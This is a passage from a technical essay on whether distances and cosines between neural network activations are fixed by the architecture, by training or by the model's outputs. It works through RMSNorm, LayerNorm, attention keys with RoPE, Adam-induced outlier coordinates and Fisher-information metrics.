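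If activations are stretched along one axis before RMSNorm, no fixed matrix applied afterward can correct for it, because RMSNorm divides each vector by a different amount. With d = 2, RMSNorm turns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) into (1.41, 0), (0, 1.41) and (1, 1). If we first multiply the first entry by 10, the results are (1.41, 0), (0, 1.41) and (1.41, 0.14). The first two results are the same as before, so a correcting matrix would have to leave them unchanged. Only the identity matrix does that, and it leaves the third result wrong.

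This kind of change therefore preserves cosines and the ratios between Euclidean distances, but not the distances themselves, so a distance of 5 in the stream has meaning only relative to another distance. (Most implementations add a tiny constant under the square root to avoid dividing by zero, so the freedom to rescale is very slightly inexact.) If a, b and c from the two-unit network were vectors in such a stream, cos(a, b) would stay at 0.80 and cos(a, c) at 0.976 under any such change.

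*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) gives the same freedom, one positive number and one orthogonal matrix, and notes that all layers must share them. *ARO* (2026) extends this requirement to the token embeddings and the output weights. Since the stream rotates the same way at every layer, we can also compare activations from different layers of one model.

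Papers often describe the allowed changes of basis more loosely. The introduction to Karasan (2026), *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, mentions an "invertible change of basis", although the analysis that follows uses only rotations and reflections. Any invertible change is allowed for a table of word embeddings that is multiplied directly by a weight matrix, but not for a stream that passes through RMSNorm before every layer. Cosine in that stream would be arbitrary if any invertible change were allowed, but rotations and reflections preserve it.

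This site also nearly meets the further requirement that the network select one metric from among the invariant ones. Suppose an inner product uᵀGv, with the matrix G chosen in advance, must give the same values after every rotation. If G gave different lengths to unit vectors in two directions, rotating one onto the other would change its length. So G must be a multiple of the identity, and the usual dot product is the only candidate, up to scale.

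This argument applies only to a G chosen in advance. An analyst can instead calculate G from the activations, for example by whitening them, or rescaling the space so that they vary equally in every direction. If the stream rotates, this G rotates with it, and the whitened distances stay the same. These distances can still differ from the raw ones, and RMSNorm gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

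Invariance also does not determine whether to use cosine or Euclidean distance. RMSNorm discards length, which favours cosine, because the next layer computes the same result for (2, 1) and (4, 2). But that layer adds its result to the original vectors. If it adds (0, 1) to both, they become (2, 2) and (4, 3), which point in different directions. The same addition turns a longer vector less, so a vector's length affects what later layers receive. Length stops mattering only at the last normalization layer, because nothing is added to the residual stream after it.

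*Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) shows that if we leave the learned gains in place and they differ between coordinates, the only rotations or reflections still available are those that reorder coordinates or reverse their signs. This may matter for whether the stream has privileged axes, but it doesn't affect cosine, which all rotations and reflections preserve.

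It matters exactly where we read the activations. Cosine is fixed just before the normalization layer applies its gains but arbitrary immediately afterward, because we can multiply one gain by 10 and divide the matching column of the next weight matrix by 10. This is the same unequal rescaling as in the two-unit network.

The derivation covers only linear changes applied to the whole stream. Other changes of weights might also preserve the function. According to *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026), nobody has yet fully characterized the symmetries of a deep model across its layers. "Cosine survives" therefore means only that cosine survives every change in this linear family.

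### An experiment with rotated language models

Rotations preserve distances but can disrupt other measurements that seem just as geometric. Karasan tested parallel analysis, which estimates how many directions of variation in a set of activations stand out from noise. The method calculates the variance along each main direction, then independently shuffles each coordinate's values across the tokens and recalculates the variances. It counts the main directions in order of decreasing variance, stopping at the first whose variance doesn't exceed the level expected from the shuffled data.

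Rotating the activations doesn't change the variances along their main directions, but it does change the comparison level obtained by shuffling. If all the variation lies along one coordinate, shuffling that coordinate leaves its variance the same, so no direction exceeds the comparison level and the count is 0. If we rotate the activations so that this variation is spread over three coordinates, shuffling breaks the correlation between them. This lowers the comparison level, and the count can become 1.

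Karasan applied five rotations to each of five small language models and checked that their outputs stayed the same. In a control experiment on the four models with RMSNorm, a single rotation changed the count for 1,141 of 1,200 texts, while repeating the standard version of the method with a new random shuffle and no rotation changed it for 74. Karasan also used the method to classify whether a text contained the evidence for an answer, and rotation changed a median of 26% of these classifications.

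Two alternative scores that depend only on inner products changed by at most about 0.00000005, which is rounding error, and were about as good at the classification. Raw cosine also depends only on inner products. The experiment shows that holding the architecture fixed still rules out some measurements in current use, but not cosine in this stream.

### The residual stream with LayerNorm

LayerNorm first subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, so adding the same number c to every entry doesn't change its result. Suppose we add c to every entry of every token embedding in a transformer that reads its residual stream only through LayerNorm. At every layer, each residual stream vector x becomes x + c·**1**, where **1** is the vector of all ones. LayerNorm removes this shift before each layer uses the vector, so the model's outputs don't change.

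The raw cosines can change greatly. For example, u = (1, −1, 0) and v = (0, 1, −1) have a cosine of −0.5. Adding c = 10 to every coordinate gives (11, 9, 10) and (10, 11, 9), whose cosine is 299/302, or about 0.99. As c grows, the cosine between any two vectors approaches 1.

The Euclidean distance stays the same here, but we can also add different multiples of **1** to different tokens. If we add 10 to each entry of u and subtract 10 from each entry of v, the cosine becomes −0.997 and the Euclidean distance rises from 2.4 to 34.7, but the outputs stay the same. A model with LayerNorm therefore fixes neither the raw Euclidean distance nor the raw cosine distance in its residual stream.

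If we subtract from each activation the mean of its entries before comparing them, the all-ones component disappears. The rest is normalized as in RMSNorm, so the same argument applies. The cosine between centred activations is therefore fixed, and so are the ratios of the distances between them.

*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) writes LayerNorm as RMSNorm applied to a centred vector, followed by the learned gains and biases. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* uses the same fact to convert a LayerNorm transformer into an RMSNorm one, by removing the all-ones component from everything that writes to the residual stream. The converted model computes the same function, but its raw cosines differ from the original's wherever the original activations had nonzero means, so the same two words can have different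 similarities in the two models.

In a LayerNorm model, the change that disrupts raw cosine isn't a rotation, so it is easy to miss if we consider only rotations. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that LayerNorm treats the all-ones direction differently from the others, so it doesn't allow every rotation. Van Nierop (2024), in *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, and Karasan therefore consider only changes that keep the all-ones vector fixed, and all of those preserve raw cosine.

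### Queries and keys

Attention heads give much less support to raw distances. A head uses a query q and a key k only through their dot product, so we can multiply every query by any invertible matrix S and every key by the inverse of its transpose, S⁻ᵀ. As Morrow (2026) shows in *Multi-Head Self Attention Is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, the two changes cancel:

(Sq)ᵀ(S⁻ᵀk) = qᵀSᵀS⁻ᵀk = qᵀk

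The same is true of the values and the weights that map them back to the stream. Conversely, *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) proves that, under mild conditions, two sets of attention weights that compute the same function differ only by such matrices and by the order of the heads.

If the keys have a bias, we can also add a fixed vector t to all of them. This adds the same number, qᵀt, to every score for a given query, so the softmax produces the same attention weights. But a large enough t moves all the cosines between keys towards 1, much as the all-ones vector does in the stream.

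Most current language models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which restricts this freedom. RoPE divides the entries of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different speed for each pair. The score becomes qᵀR(τ)k, where τ is the distance between the two tokens and R(τ) applies the rotations. S cancels at every distance only if applying it before or after the rotations gives the same result. When all the speeds differ, S cannot mix one pair with another. Yao and colleagues derive that S can then only rotate and scale each pair, and Tran and colleagues prove, again under mild conditions, that attention with RoPE has no other freedom in its queries and keys.

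Llama-2-70B has 64 query heads per layer, which share 8 sets of keys with 128 entries each. By Morrow's count, with 64 separate heads and no RoPE, the symmetry group of each layer's queries and keys would have 64 × 128² = 1,048,576 free parameters. Sharing the keys reduces this to 131,072, and RoPE reduces it to 8 × 128 = 1,024. But those 1,024 parameters include a separate scale for each pair of entries, and unequal scaling can change cosines. The same model's residual stream allows rotations with tens of millions of free parameters, and every rotation preserves cosines. The size of a symmetry group is therefore a poor guide to whether it preserves cosines.

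At least one practical method relies on the cosines between keys. A language model caches the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recalculating them, and this cache can take up a lot of memory for long texts. In *KEYDIFF*, Park, Jones and colleagues (2025) propose discarding the tokens whose keys are most similar to the rest. Their method averages the keys in a head's cache, calculates the cosine between each key and the average, and keeps the tokens with the lowest cosines. They had noticed that these tokens tend to receive the most attention.

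On LongBench, a set of long-text tasks, it kept two Llama models within 0.04% of their full-cache performance with the cache limited to about 8,000 tokens. With a limit of about 6,000 tokens, the models lost at most 1.5%.

But which tokens KeyDiff keeps depends on the free scales. For example, suppose a head with two RoPE pairs has two cached keys, k₁ = (2, 0, 2, 0) and k₂ = (1, 0, 4, 0), and room for only one. Their average, (1.5, 0, 3, 0), has cosine 0.95 with k₁ and 0.98 with k₂, so KeyDiff discards k₂. Dividing the second pair of every key by 4 and multiplying the second pair of every query by 4 leaves every attention score unchanged, but the keys become (2, 0, 0.5, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 0). Their cosines with their new average are 0.98 and 0.95, so KeyDiff now discards k₁. The two versions of the model behave identically with a full cache but may behave differently once KeyDiff has removed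 a token.

Yao and colleagues, who raise this objection, don't dispute the benchmark results. They dispute the explanation in terms of the geometry of keys, since that geometry isn't a property of the computation. They suggest measuring how different two keys are by the average squared change in attention score when one replaces the other:

d(k₁, k₂)² = (k₁ − k₂)ᵀΩ(k₁ − k₂)

Here Ω is the average of qqᵀ over the queries that occur. If we multiply the queries by S and the keys by S⁻ᵀ, the changes in Ω and k₁ − k₂ cancel. The formula reduces to ordinary Euclidean distance, up to a constant factor, when the queries are spread equally in all directions. KeyDiff may succeed because trained models come close enough to this condition for raw cosine to be useful. If so, its success comes from how training set the weights, because the architecture allows other scales.

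### The sites compared

The table shows whether each change discussed above preserves each raw distance, assuming that the number of units is fixed and no units are redundant.

| Site | Available changes | Euclidean distance | Cosine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After ReLU | Reordering units, positive scaling of each unit | Changes | Changes |
| After a sigmoid, with biases | Reordering units, replacing h with 1 − h | Same | Changes, unless measured from 0.5 |
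| After GELU, ungated | Reordering units | Same | Same |
| In a gated layer | Reordering units, scaling of each unit | Changes | Changes |
| Residual stream, RMSNorm | One rotation or reflection and one scale for the whole stream | Same up to one factor | Same |
| Residual stream, LayerNorm | As for RMSNorm after centring, plus any multiple of the all-ones vector | Changes; after centring, same up to one factor | Changes; after centring, same |
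| After RMSNorm and its gains | Rotation or reflection, then scaling of each coordinate | Changes | Changes |
| Keys, without RoPE | Any invertible matrix, and translation if keys have a bias | Changes | Changes |
| Keys, with RoPE | A rotation and a scaling for each pair | Changes | Changes |

### Copying units

The assumption about the number of units is carrying a lot of weight. Go back to the original two-unit network, where unit 2 has an outgoing weight of 1. Instead of rescaling it, make 100 identical copies, each with an outgoing weight of 0.01. The copies together contribute exactly what unit 2 did, so the function is the same. But a difference in unit 2 now appears 100 times in the squared distance:

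d(a, b) = √(1² + 100·1²) ≈ 10.05

d(a, c) = 2

Multiplying unit 2 by 10 gave these same distances and cosines. Copying works for any φ, so it also works for sigmoid and GELU units, which we couldn't rescale. The architecture fixed Euclidean distance at those sites only because we weren't allowed to add units.

A defender can insist on this rule because the number of units is part of the architecture, and a network with 101 units is plainly a different object from one with 2. Still, engineers usually choose a layer's width to suit their budget, and it would be strange if the similarity of two inputs depended on that choice when the function the network computes did not.

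The rule also does not exclude the problem if a network has more units than it needs. Suppose the layer always has 101 units. One version uses 1 unit for the first input and 100 for the second. Another uses 100 for the first and 1 for the second, with outgoing weights adjusted to match. In the first version, d(a, b) is 10.05 and d(a, c) is 2, so c is closer to a than b is. In the second, d(a, b) is still 10.05 but d(a, c) is 20, so b is closer. Both versions have the same width and the same outputs. The intertwiner group does not include this change because it contains only transformations that work for every setting of the weights, and this one works only if the network has duplicate units. The theorem by Theiss and colleagues uses the same kind of redundancy.

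The simplest form of the objection from redundancy, which relies on copying coordinates, works against distances after a sigmoid or GELU but not against cosine in an RMSNorm residual stream. If we copy one coordinate of the stream 100 times, vectors with a large value in that coordinate become much longer than the others. RMSNorm then shrinks them more, and later weights can't correct for this, so the function changes. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* describes a way to widen the stream without changing the function, using a rectangular matrix whose columns have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Such a matrix preserves every dot product, so the wider stream has the same cosines as the narrower one.

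## The case that training fixes the geometry

The arguments from symmetry cover every setting of the weights that would give the same outputs, but a trained network has only one of these settings, and training selected it. During training, an optimizer adjusts the weights step by step to reduce an objective, usually the loss plus a regularizer, which is a penalty that is larger for some weights than for others. On this view, the objective and optimizer together determine which of the equivalent settings the network has, so the distances between its activations are facts about that network.

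### How a regularizer selects a scale

The most common regularizer is weight decay, which in its simplest form adds up the squares of all the weights. For unit 2 of the two-unit network, with its incoming weight of s and outgoing weight of 1/s, the penalty is

s² + 1/s²

The sum of the squared weights is 2 when s = 1 and 100.01 when s = 10. For any two weights p and q with a fixed positive product, p² + q² = (p − q)² + 2pq is smallest when p = q. So weight decay selects the version with s = 1, where b is nearer to a in Euclidean distance and c is more similar to a by cosine.

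Weight decay also deals with copied units, which were a problem for the view that the architecture fixes the distances. Suppose several copies replace unit 2, and one of them supplies a share p of its contribution to the output. The penalty is smallest when both of that copy's weights are √p, which gives a penalty of 2p. The shares add up to 1, so the total penalty is still 2. Each copy's activation is √p times the original, so it contributes p times the original squared difference between two inputs, and these contributions add up to the original squared difference. The distances d(a, b) and d(a, c) therefore stay at 1.41 and 2 however unit 2 is divided. Two units that cancel each other out increase the penalty without affecting the output, so weight decay shrinks them to zero.

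The same reasoning explains why the cosines that Steck and colleagues study are unique when the objective penalizes the user and item embeddings separately. At the solution of that objective, users and items have equal total squared values along every direction. Suppose we stretch the users along one direction, multiplying their squared values by g, and shrink the items to compensate, dividing theirs by g. The penalty along that direction changes from 2 units to g + 1/g units, which is greater than 2 unless g = 1. Rotations and reflections are the only invertible matrices that stretch no direction, and they preserve every cosine.

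Steck and colleagues leave open whether these unique cosines are the best measure of similarity in meaning. They also cite evidence that the other objective, which leaves the scales free and therefore the cosines arbitrary, predicts better on new data. An engineer who cares only about prediction may therefore have good reason to choose it.

A unique solution also depends on choices made before training. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are lengths in metres, and someone converts x₂ to centimetres. To compute the same function of the two lengths, unit 2's weights must now multiply to 0.01, so weight decay makes each of them 0.1. Unit 2's activation is then 0.1 × 100x₂ = 10x₂. This gives a = (2, 10), b = (1, 20) and c = (4, 10), the rescaled version in which both rankings reverse.

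Penalizing activations rather than incoming weights, as Steck and colleagues' objective does for users, would avoid this dependence on units but introduce a dependence on the training data. If a, b and c were the whole training set, unit 2 would have 1.37 times the scale of unit 1, because its values are smaller. With other training inputs, the ratio could exceed √3, and c would then become nearer to a.

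### Embeddings with length 1

Bouhsine proposes a different way for training to fix cosines, by rescaling every embedding to length 1 inside the loss. Rescaling only after training doesn't help, because the optimizer and regularizer have already determined some diagonal matrix D. Bouhsine regards the resulting angles as artefacts of the optimizer's path. This defence therefore supports cosine only where the objective constrained the angles, and doesn't support the broader view that any geometry training leaves behind is meaningful.

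The earlier example with two items exposed a gap in Bouhsine's proof, which we can repair with an extra condition. If replacing an item embedding b with D⁻¹b leaves its length at 1, then

(1/d₁² − 1)b₁² + … + (1/d_k² − 1)b_k² = 0

where d₁, …, d_k are the positive diagonal entries of D. Each item gives one linear equation in k unknowns, with the item's squared coordinates as coefficients. If the vectors of squared coordinates span the whole k-dimensional space, the only solution is D = I, and the result holds.

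In the earlier example, both items have squared coordinates of about (0.5, 0.5), so they give the same equation. Adding an item at (1, 0) forces d₁ to be 1, and the first equation then forces d₂ to be 1. For diagonal matrices, k suitable items are enough, but as before, ruling out every other invertible matrix takes more items.

Bouhsine's examples of suitable training include CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. CLIP's loss uses the cosine between an image and a caption, not between two images. If two images each have a cosine of 0.8 with the same caption, the cosine between the images can be anything from 0.28 to 1. Many images and captions together may narrow this range to a single value, but the loss doesn't directly reward placing similar images close together. SimCLR, another of Bouhsine's examples, compares images with images, so its loss uses the same kind of cosine that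 an analyst would later calculate. In either model, fixing the lengths of the final embeddings doesn't fix the scales in earlier layers.

### How an optimizer selects a scale

Without a regularizer, the scale depends on the initial weights and the optimizer. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, the rate at which the loss increases with that weight. Suppose a unit has incoming weight w and outgoing weight v, and the loss depends on them only through their product. The gradient is then vg for w and wg for v, where g is the derivative of the loss with respect to wv. In a small step of size η, w² and v² each change by about −2ηwvg, so w² − v² stays close to its initial value.

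Adam, long the standard optimizer for language models, keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of its squared gradient. It divides the first by the square root of the second to get the step. If we simplify Adam by using only the current gradient, every weight moves by the same amount, up or down. As long as w and v are both positive, they move in the same direction, so w − v keeps its initial value instead.

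The choice of optimizer can decide which activation is nearer to a. Suppose both weights of unit 1 start at 0.1, while unit 2 starts with an incoming weight of 1.5 and an outgoing weight of 0.1. We train only these four weights until the network computes f. Both optimizers bring both weights of unit 1 to 1. For unit 2, SGD ends with an incoming weight of about 1.62, and the simplified Adam ends with about 1.92. The distance from a to b is therefore 1.90 after SGD and 2.17 after Adam, while the distance from a to c is 2 in both. So b is nearer to a after SGD and c is nearer after Adam, even though the two networks have the same starting weights, data and final function.

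In this example, weight decay gradually removes the difference between w and v under either optimizer, so a long enough run would end near s = 1. After a shorter run, s would still depend partly on its starting value.

### Outlier coordinates and Adam

The clearest sign that the optimizer affects a large language model's activations is that a small number of coordinates take very large values. In their 2023 work on privileged bases, Elhage and colleagues looked for these coordinates in a 200-million-parameter model, counting any value above 6 or below −6 as an outlier. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the residual stream's 1,280 coordinates had at least one outlier across their test texts.

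They also measured kurtosis, which is high when a few entries of a vector are much larger than the rest. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the entries' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of their average squared deviation. If the model's features pointed in random directions, each would be spread over all the coordinates, and the entries would be roughly normally distributed, with a kurtosis of 3. The actual kurtosis was far higher, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when they randomly rotated the activations.

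Such outliers were puzzling because the architecture gives no reason for them to line up with the coordinates. Replacing LayerNorm, which treats coordinates separately, with an RMSNorm that has a single scale left the outliers in place. Rounding errors could also favour some coordinates, but the earlier test with rotated weights had shown that the finished model didn't depend on its axes.

Elhage and colleagues then trained new models with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers that read from it and write to it. These models learned as well as the original, and the kurtosis of their residual streams was almost exactly 3. The outliers reappeared in the coordinates where the layers did their calculations if all layers shared one rotation, but nearly vanished if each layer had its own. The remaining candidate cause was the Adam optimizer, which calculates a separate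 step size for every weight and so treats the axes in which the weights are stored differently from other directions. Elhage and colleagues did not consider the evidence for this conclusive.

*From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) later tested Adam directly by training versions of GPT-2, a small language model, with different optimizers. The kurtosis was 140 with Adam, 70 with RMSProp (which also adapts the step size for each weight) and about 3 with SGD. The SGD model also predicted text worst, so outliers might have appeared in it with more training. But Kaul and colleagues also built a version of Adam that calculates its averages in rotated coordinates, and this removed the outliers without making the model worse.

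In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) reached a similar result with SOAP, an optimizer that runs Adam in coordinates derived from the gradients. They measured kurtosis differently, with a minimum of 1 when all coordinates have the same typical size. In a language model with 125 million parameters, replacing Adam with SOAP lowered average kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1 and slightly improved predictions. In an image classifier that Adam and SGD trained at similar speeds, SGD again produced weaker outliers.

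Large outliers seem to result from the combination of Adam and normalization layers. He et al. trained models with 7 billion parameters, all with Adam. Kurtosis exceeded 600 in the standard architecture but stayed below 10 in one without the usual normalization layers, and the two models predicted text equally well.

Adam's performance also depends on the choice of axes. Zhang, Maes and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, prove that rotating the space of weights only rotates the path that SGD with momentum takes. Adam lacks this property. A random rotation of the whole weight space slowed training with Adam by 16% for GPT-2 and 96% for an image transformer, but made little difference for ResNet-50, an older type of image classifier. This rotation mixed weights from different layers, so it was much more disruptive than Elhage and colleagues'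 rotations of the stream. When Zhang and colleagues mixed only weights leading to the same unit, training did not slow down.

Developers can also use optimizers without this preference. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) describes Muon, which adjusts each weight matrix as a whole. If we rotate the stream, Muon's update to a matrix rotates with it. Kimi K2's developers trained the trillion-parameter model with a variant of Muon. Developers who use Muon usually still train embeddings and biases with Adam, so some preference for particular axes may remain.

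Researchers disagree about whether outliers do anything useful, but their findings are compatible. *S2D* (2026) concludes from the optimizer experiments that the outliers' extreme size is mostly an artefact of training. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) finds that some last-layer outliers help models predict common words, and that removing very few of them noticeably harms performance. A model may come to rely on a large coordinate that Adam produced, while a model trained with a different optimizer does the same job another way. The outlier would then be part of how the first model works, but the function would not require it.

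### What large coordinates do to cosine

These experiments are about axes, which don't by themselves determine distances. Cosine distance depends on whether the activations share a large component, which can lie along one coordinate or be spread over all of them.

A large coordinate with the same value for every input acts like the translations discussed earlier, pushing all the cosines towards 1 and sometimes changing their order. For example, if we add a third coordinate of 50 to each activation in the original two-unit network, cos(a, b) becomes 0.9996 and cos(a, c) becomes 0.9992, so b is now more similar to a than c is. If the large coordinate varies between inputs, it can determine the ranking almost by itself.

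*Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) uses this effect to explain why certain tokens from unrelated images have very similar activations in vision models.

He and colleagues found a similar connection in a language model with 1.2 billion parameters. The layer with the strongest outliers, where kurtosis peaked above 1,000, also had the most similar activations across inputs, with average similarity peaking above 0.8. They explain this with an identity. If X is the table of activations, with one row per input, the squared entries of XXᵀ have the same sum as those of XᵀX. High similarity between inputs makes the first sum large, so the second must be large too. That requires either a few very large coordinates or strong correlations between coordinates. An optimizer that prevents outliers may therefore leave the similarities high and produce correlated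 coordinates instead.

The most extensive recent measurements are in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026), which compares 19 similarity measures on 19 text models. It tests how well each measure's ranking of sentence pairs matches the labels in seven datasets. In ten models whose variance was spread over many coordinates, the best alternative improved on cosine's rank correlation by 0.001 on average. In the nine models where a single coordinate held more than 1% of the variance, the average improvement was 0.055. Across all 19 models, the highest-variance coordinate's share of the variance had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the improvement.

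Parupudi then removed the directions with the most variance. In the nine affected models, cosine recovered most of what it had lost, and the advantage of the other measures nearly disappeared. The nine included even E5-Mistral, whose training objective used cosine. So training can constrain cosines directly and still leave them a worse guide to meaning than another measure on the same activations.

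One of the best alternatives ignores the sizes of the coordinates and compares only their order within each vector. This limits the influence of a single huge value, but rotating the activations changes the order. The measure may work well only because Adam tends to concentrate the large values in a few coordinates. In a residual stream with RMSNorm, cosine is invariant under rotation, but it agrees less well with human judgements than the order-based measure does.

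A small change to the architecture can also reduce the outliers while preserving their function. According to *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026), a large coordinate makes RMSNorm shrink all the others, which lets the model control their size. The paper adds a learned scale for each coordinate just before RMSNorm, so the model can create the large value there instead of storing it in the stream. In a model with 24.6 billion parameters, this reduced the largest activation from 1,960 to 988. But if every layer reads the stream through such scales, we can multiply any coordinate of the stream by 10 and divide its learned scales by 10 without changing the outputs. This rescaling can change the cosines between activations in the stream, so the architecture no longer fixes them and only training can.

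The training data also affects the distances. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, studied BERT, an early language model, using pairs of sentences that contained the same word. For the most common words, people judged that the word had the same meaning in 54% of pairs, while a cosine threshold classified only 25% that way. Words that were more frequent in BERT's training text had more widely scattered activations, and the cosines between those activations were lower even when Zhou and colleagues controlled for the number of meanings. Training produces these cosines, but they partly reflect how often a word occurred rather than what it means.

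### Distances across training runs

If training fixes the geometry more generally, separate runs should produce similar distances. Runs of the same training recipe usually differ in their seed, the number that determines the random starting weights and often the order of the data. Two runs can produce activations with different coordinates but exactly the same distances, if a rotation maps one set of activations to the other.

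In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) argues that this is roughly what happens. The study uses nine versions, trained from different seeds, of Pythia-70m, a language model with about 70 million parameters, and a transformer with 104,448 parameters that tracks nested brackets. For each pair of models, McCann ran the same texts through both, subtracted each model's average activation, and found the rotation or reflection that best aligned the two sets of activations.

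McCann tested the alignment with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a limited number of active features. An autoencoder trained on one Pythia model usually failed on another. Its explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average, ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 across sites. After rotation, it ranged from 0.85 to 0.99. For the bracket models, it was at least 0.97.

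These scores overstate how well the distances match. In the bracket models, the autoencoder also scored between 0.94 and 0.98 on random noise with the same average and covariances as the real activations. It can therefore score well on a cloud of points with the right overall shape even if the individual points, which determine the distances between particular inputs, are in the wrong places.

A stricter test is whether the same features respond to the same inputs. If one model's activations were an exact rotation of the other's, a feature's responses in the two models would have a correlation of 1 once the rotation was applied. For Pythia, the average correlation after rotation was between 0.25 and 0.44, depending on the site. This may understate the similarity, because a small change in an activation can switch a feature on or off. Still, the result suggests that the runs share the broad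 shape of their activations more than the details, so they may have the same large groups of similar inputs but different nearest neighbours.

McCann also claims that the rotations between models are uniformly random, which is hard to reconcile with another result in the paper. Features from autoencoders trained separately on two Pythia models matched with an average cosine above 0.9 before any rotation was applied. Under a random rotation in 512 dimensions, the best match among several thousand features would usually have a cosine below 0.2. The features may have matched because the autoencoders started from the same random values and changed little in training, but the paper doesn't test this.

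de Varda and colleagues found further evidence that the axes aren't completely random. They compared two versions of Pythia-160M trained from different seeds, and matched units had an average correlation of 0.30, which fell slightly after a random rotation. This matters little for distances, which any rotation preserves.

Agreement up to an invertible linear map would not be enough to fix distances, because such a map can change them. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) considers idealized networks in which any invertible change of the residual stream is possible, and shows that two of them can match exactly up to such a map even if none of their coordinates match. An analyst could extract the same information from both with a linear formula, but could find different nearest neighbours in each.

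Murphy and Brostow found agreement between the cosine tables of different model families, which is more direct evidence that similarities recur and extends beyond different seeds of a single model. But it doesn't isolate the effect of training, because the models have similar architectures, learn from similar text and compute similar functions. McCann's Pythia results all come from the residual stream, where the architecture already rules out many of the changes that would distort distances. Agreement between the keys of attention heads, or between the units of gated layers, would be stronger evidence that training fixes the geometry, because the architecture doesn't fix their scales.

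Distances can also change substantially within a single training run. McCann compared one Pythia model after 3,000 training steps with the same model after 143,000. An autoencoder trained on activations from one checkpoint had an explained variance of 0.91 on those activations, but only 0.73 on the other checkpoint's, even after the best rotation. The comparison covers only one layer of one model, but it suggests that distances depend partly on when the developers stopped training.

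### What one set of weights can support

Training produces one particular set of weights, and the distances measured in it are real. Yao and colleagues accept this, but they argue that a distance that varies between sets of weights that compute the same function is a property of the weights and the training procedure, not of the function. To attribute the distance to anything more general than one run, a researcher has to show that it is stable across seeds and training runs, which they say researchers rarely do.

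Facts about one set of weights are enough for some purposes, such as compressing a particular model or searching a database with its embeddings, because the distances only have to work for that model. But a claim that language models in general represent dogs and wolves as alike requires evidence from other training runs.

Stability across seeds would not show that the network's task determines the distances, because every run might share the same arbitrary choice. Suppose two laboratories train the two-unit network with weight decay, one recording x₂ in metres and the other in centimetres. Each trains with a thousand seeds and gets the same distances every time, but the first finds that b is nearer to a, while the second finds that c is. To discover that the result depends on the unit of length, they would have to vary the unit as well as the seed.

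## The case that a network's outputs supply the metric

The two laboratories' networks give the same output for the same pair of lengths, so the researchers would have agreed if they had compared inputs by those outputs instead of by hidden activations. The fourth view uses this idea to define a metric on activations, in which two activations are close to the extent that the rest of the network produces similar outputs from them.

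### The readout of the two-unit network

The rest of the two-unit network is a readout that adds the two units. It outputs 3 for a and b and 5 for c, so a is at output distance 0 from b and 2 from c. These distances stay the same if we multiply unit 2 by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, because the outputs don't change. They also stay the same if we replace unit 2 with 100 copies, add two units that cancel out, or record one input in centimetres. Copying units changed the activation distances that the architecture had seemed to fix, and switching to centimetres changed those that weight decay had fixed.

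In general, if the readout multiplies each activation by a matrix W, the distance between outputs is

d(u, v)² = ‖Wu − Wv‖² = (u − v)ᵀWᵀW(u − v)

so the readout supplies the matrix G = WᵀW. Now multiply every activation by an invertible matrix D and replace W with WD⁻¹. The new G is

(WD⁻¹)ᵀWD⁻¹ = D⁻ᵀWᵀWD⁻¹

and the new squared distance is

(Du − Dv)ᵀD⁻ᵀWᵀWD⁻¹(Du − Dv) = (u − v)ᵀWᵀW(u − v)

which is the old one. In the two-unit network, all four entries of G are 1 before the rescaling, and afterwards they are 1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.01. The change in G exactly offsets the change in the activations. Raw distances lack this protection because they keep G at the identity whatever happens to the weights.

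### Probabilities and the Fisher information

For a language model, we have to compare probabilities rather than scores. Adding the same vector v to every unembedding changes no probability, as Nielsen showed, but it raises every score for a final activation λ by λᵀv. This amount differs from one activation to another, so the distances between their scores change.

A common measure of how far probabilities Q are from probabilities P is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

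KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y))

This is the average log ratio of the two probabilities over tokens drawn from P. It is zero only when P and Q are the same, and swapping them generally changes its value.

Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, write the model's probabilities as

P(y) = exp(λᵀγ(y) − A(λ))

where A(λ) is the log of the sum that makes them add up to 1. Suppose we move from λ to λ + δ. The log ratio of token y's old probability to its new one is A(λ + δ) − A(λ) − δᵀγ(y). Averaging over tokens gives

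KL = A(λ + δ) − A(λ) − δᵀμ

where μ is the average unembedding under the old probabilities. The first derivative of A is also μ, so the terms proportional to δ cancel. The second derivative of A is the covariance matrix of the unembeddings,

C(λ) = Σ P(y)(γ(y) − μ)(γ(y) − μ)ᵀ

so for a small step

KL ≈ ½ δᵀC(λ)δ

Statisticians call C(λ) the Fisher information. The quantity δᵀCδ is the variance of δᵀγ(y), the amount by which the step δ changes token y's score. If the step raises every score equally, the variance is zero and no probability changes.

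This metric is invariant under every linear change available at the site. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* notes that all probabilities stay the same if λ becomes Dλ and γ(y) becomes D⁻ᵀγ(y) + v. The vector v disappears when we subtract the mean, and C becomes D⁻ᵀCD⁻¹. The matrices then cancel, as they did for WᵀW.

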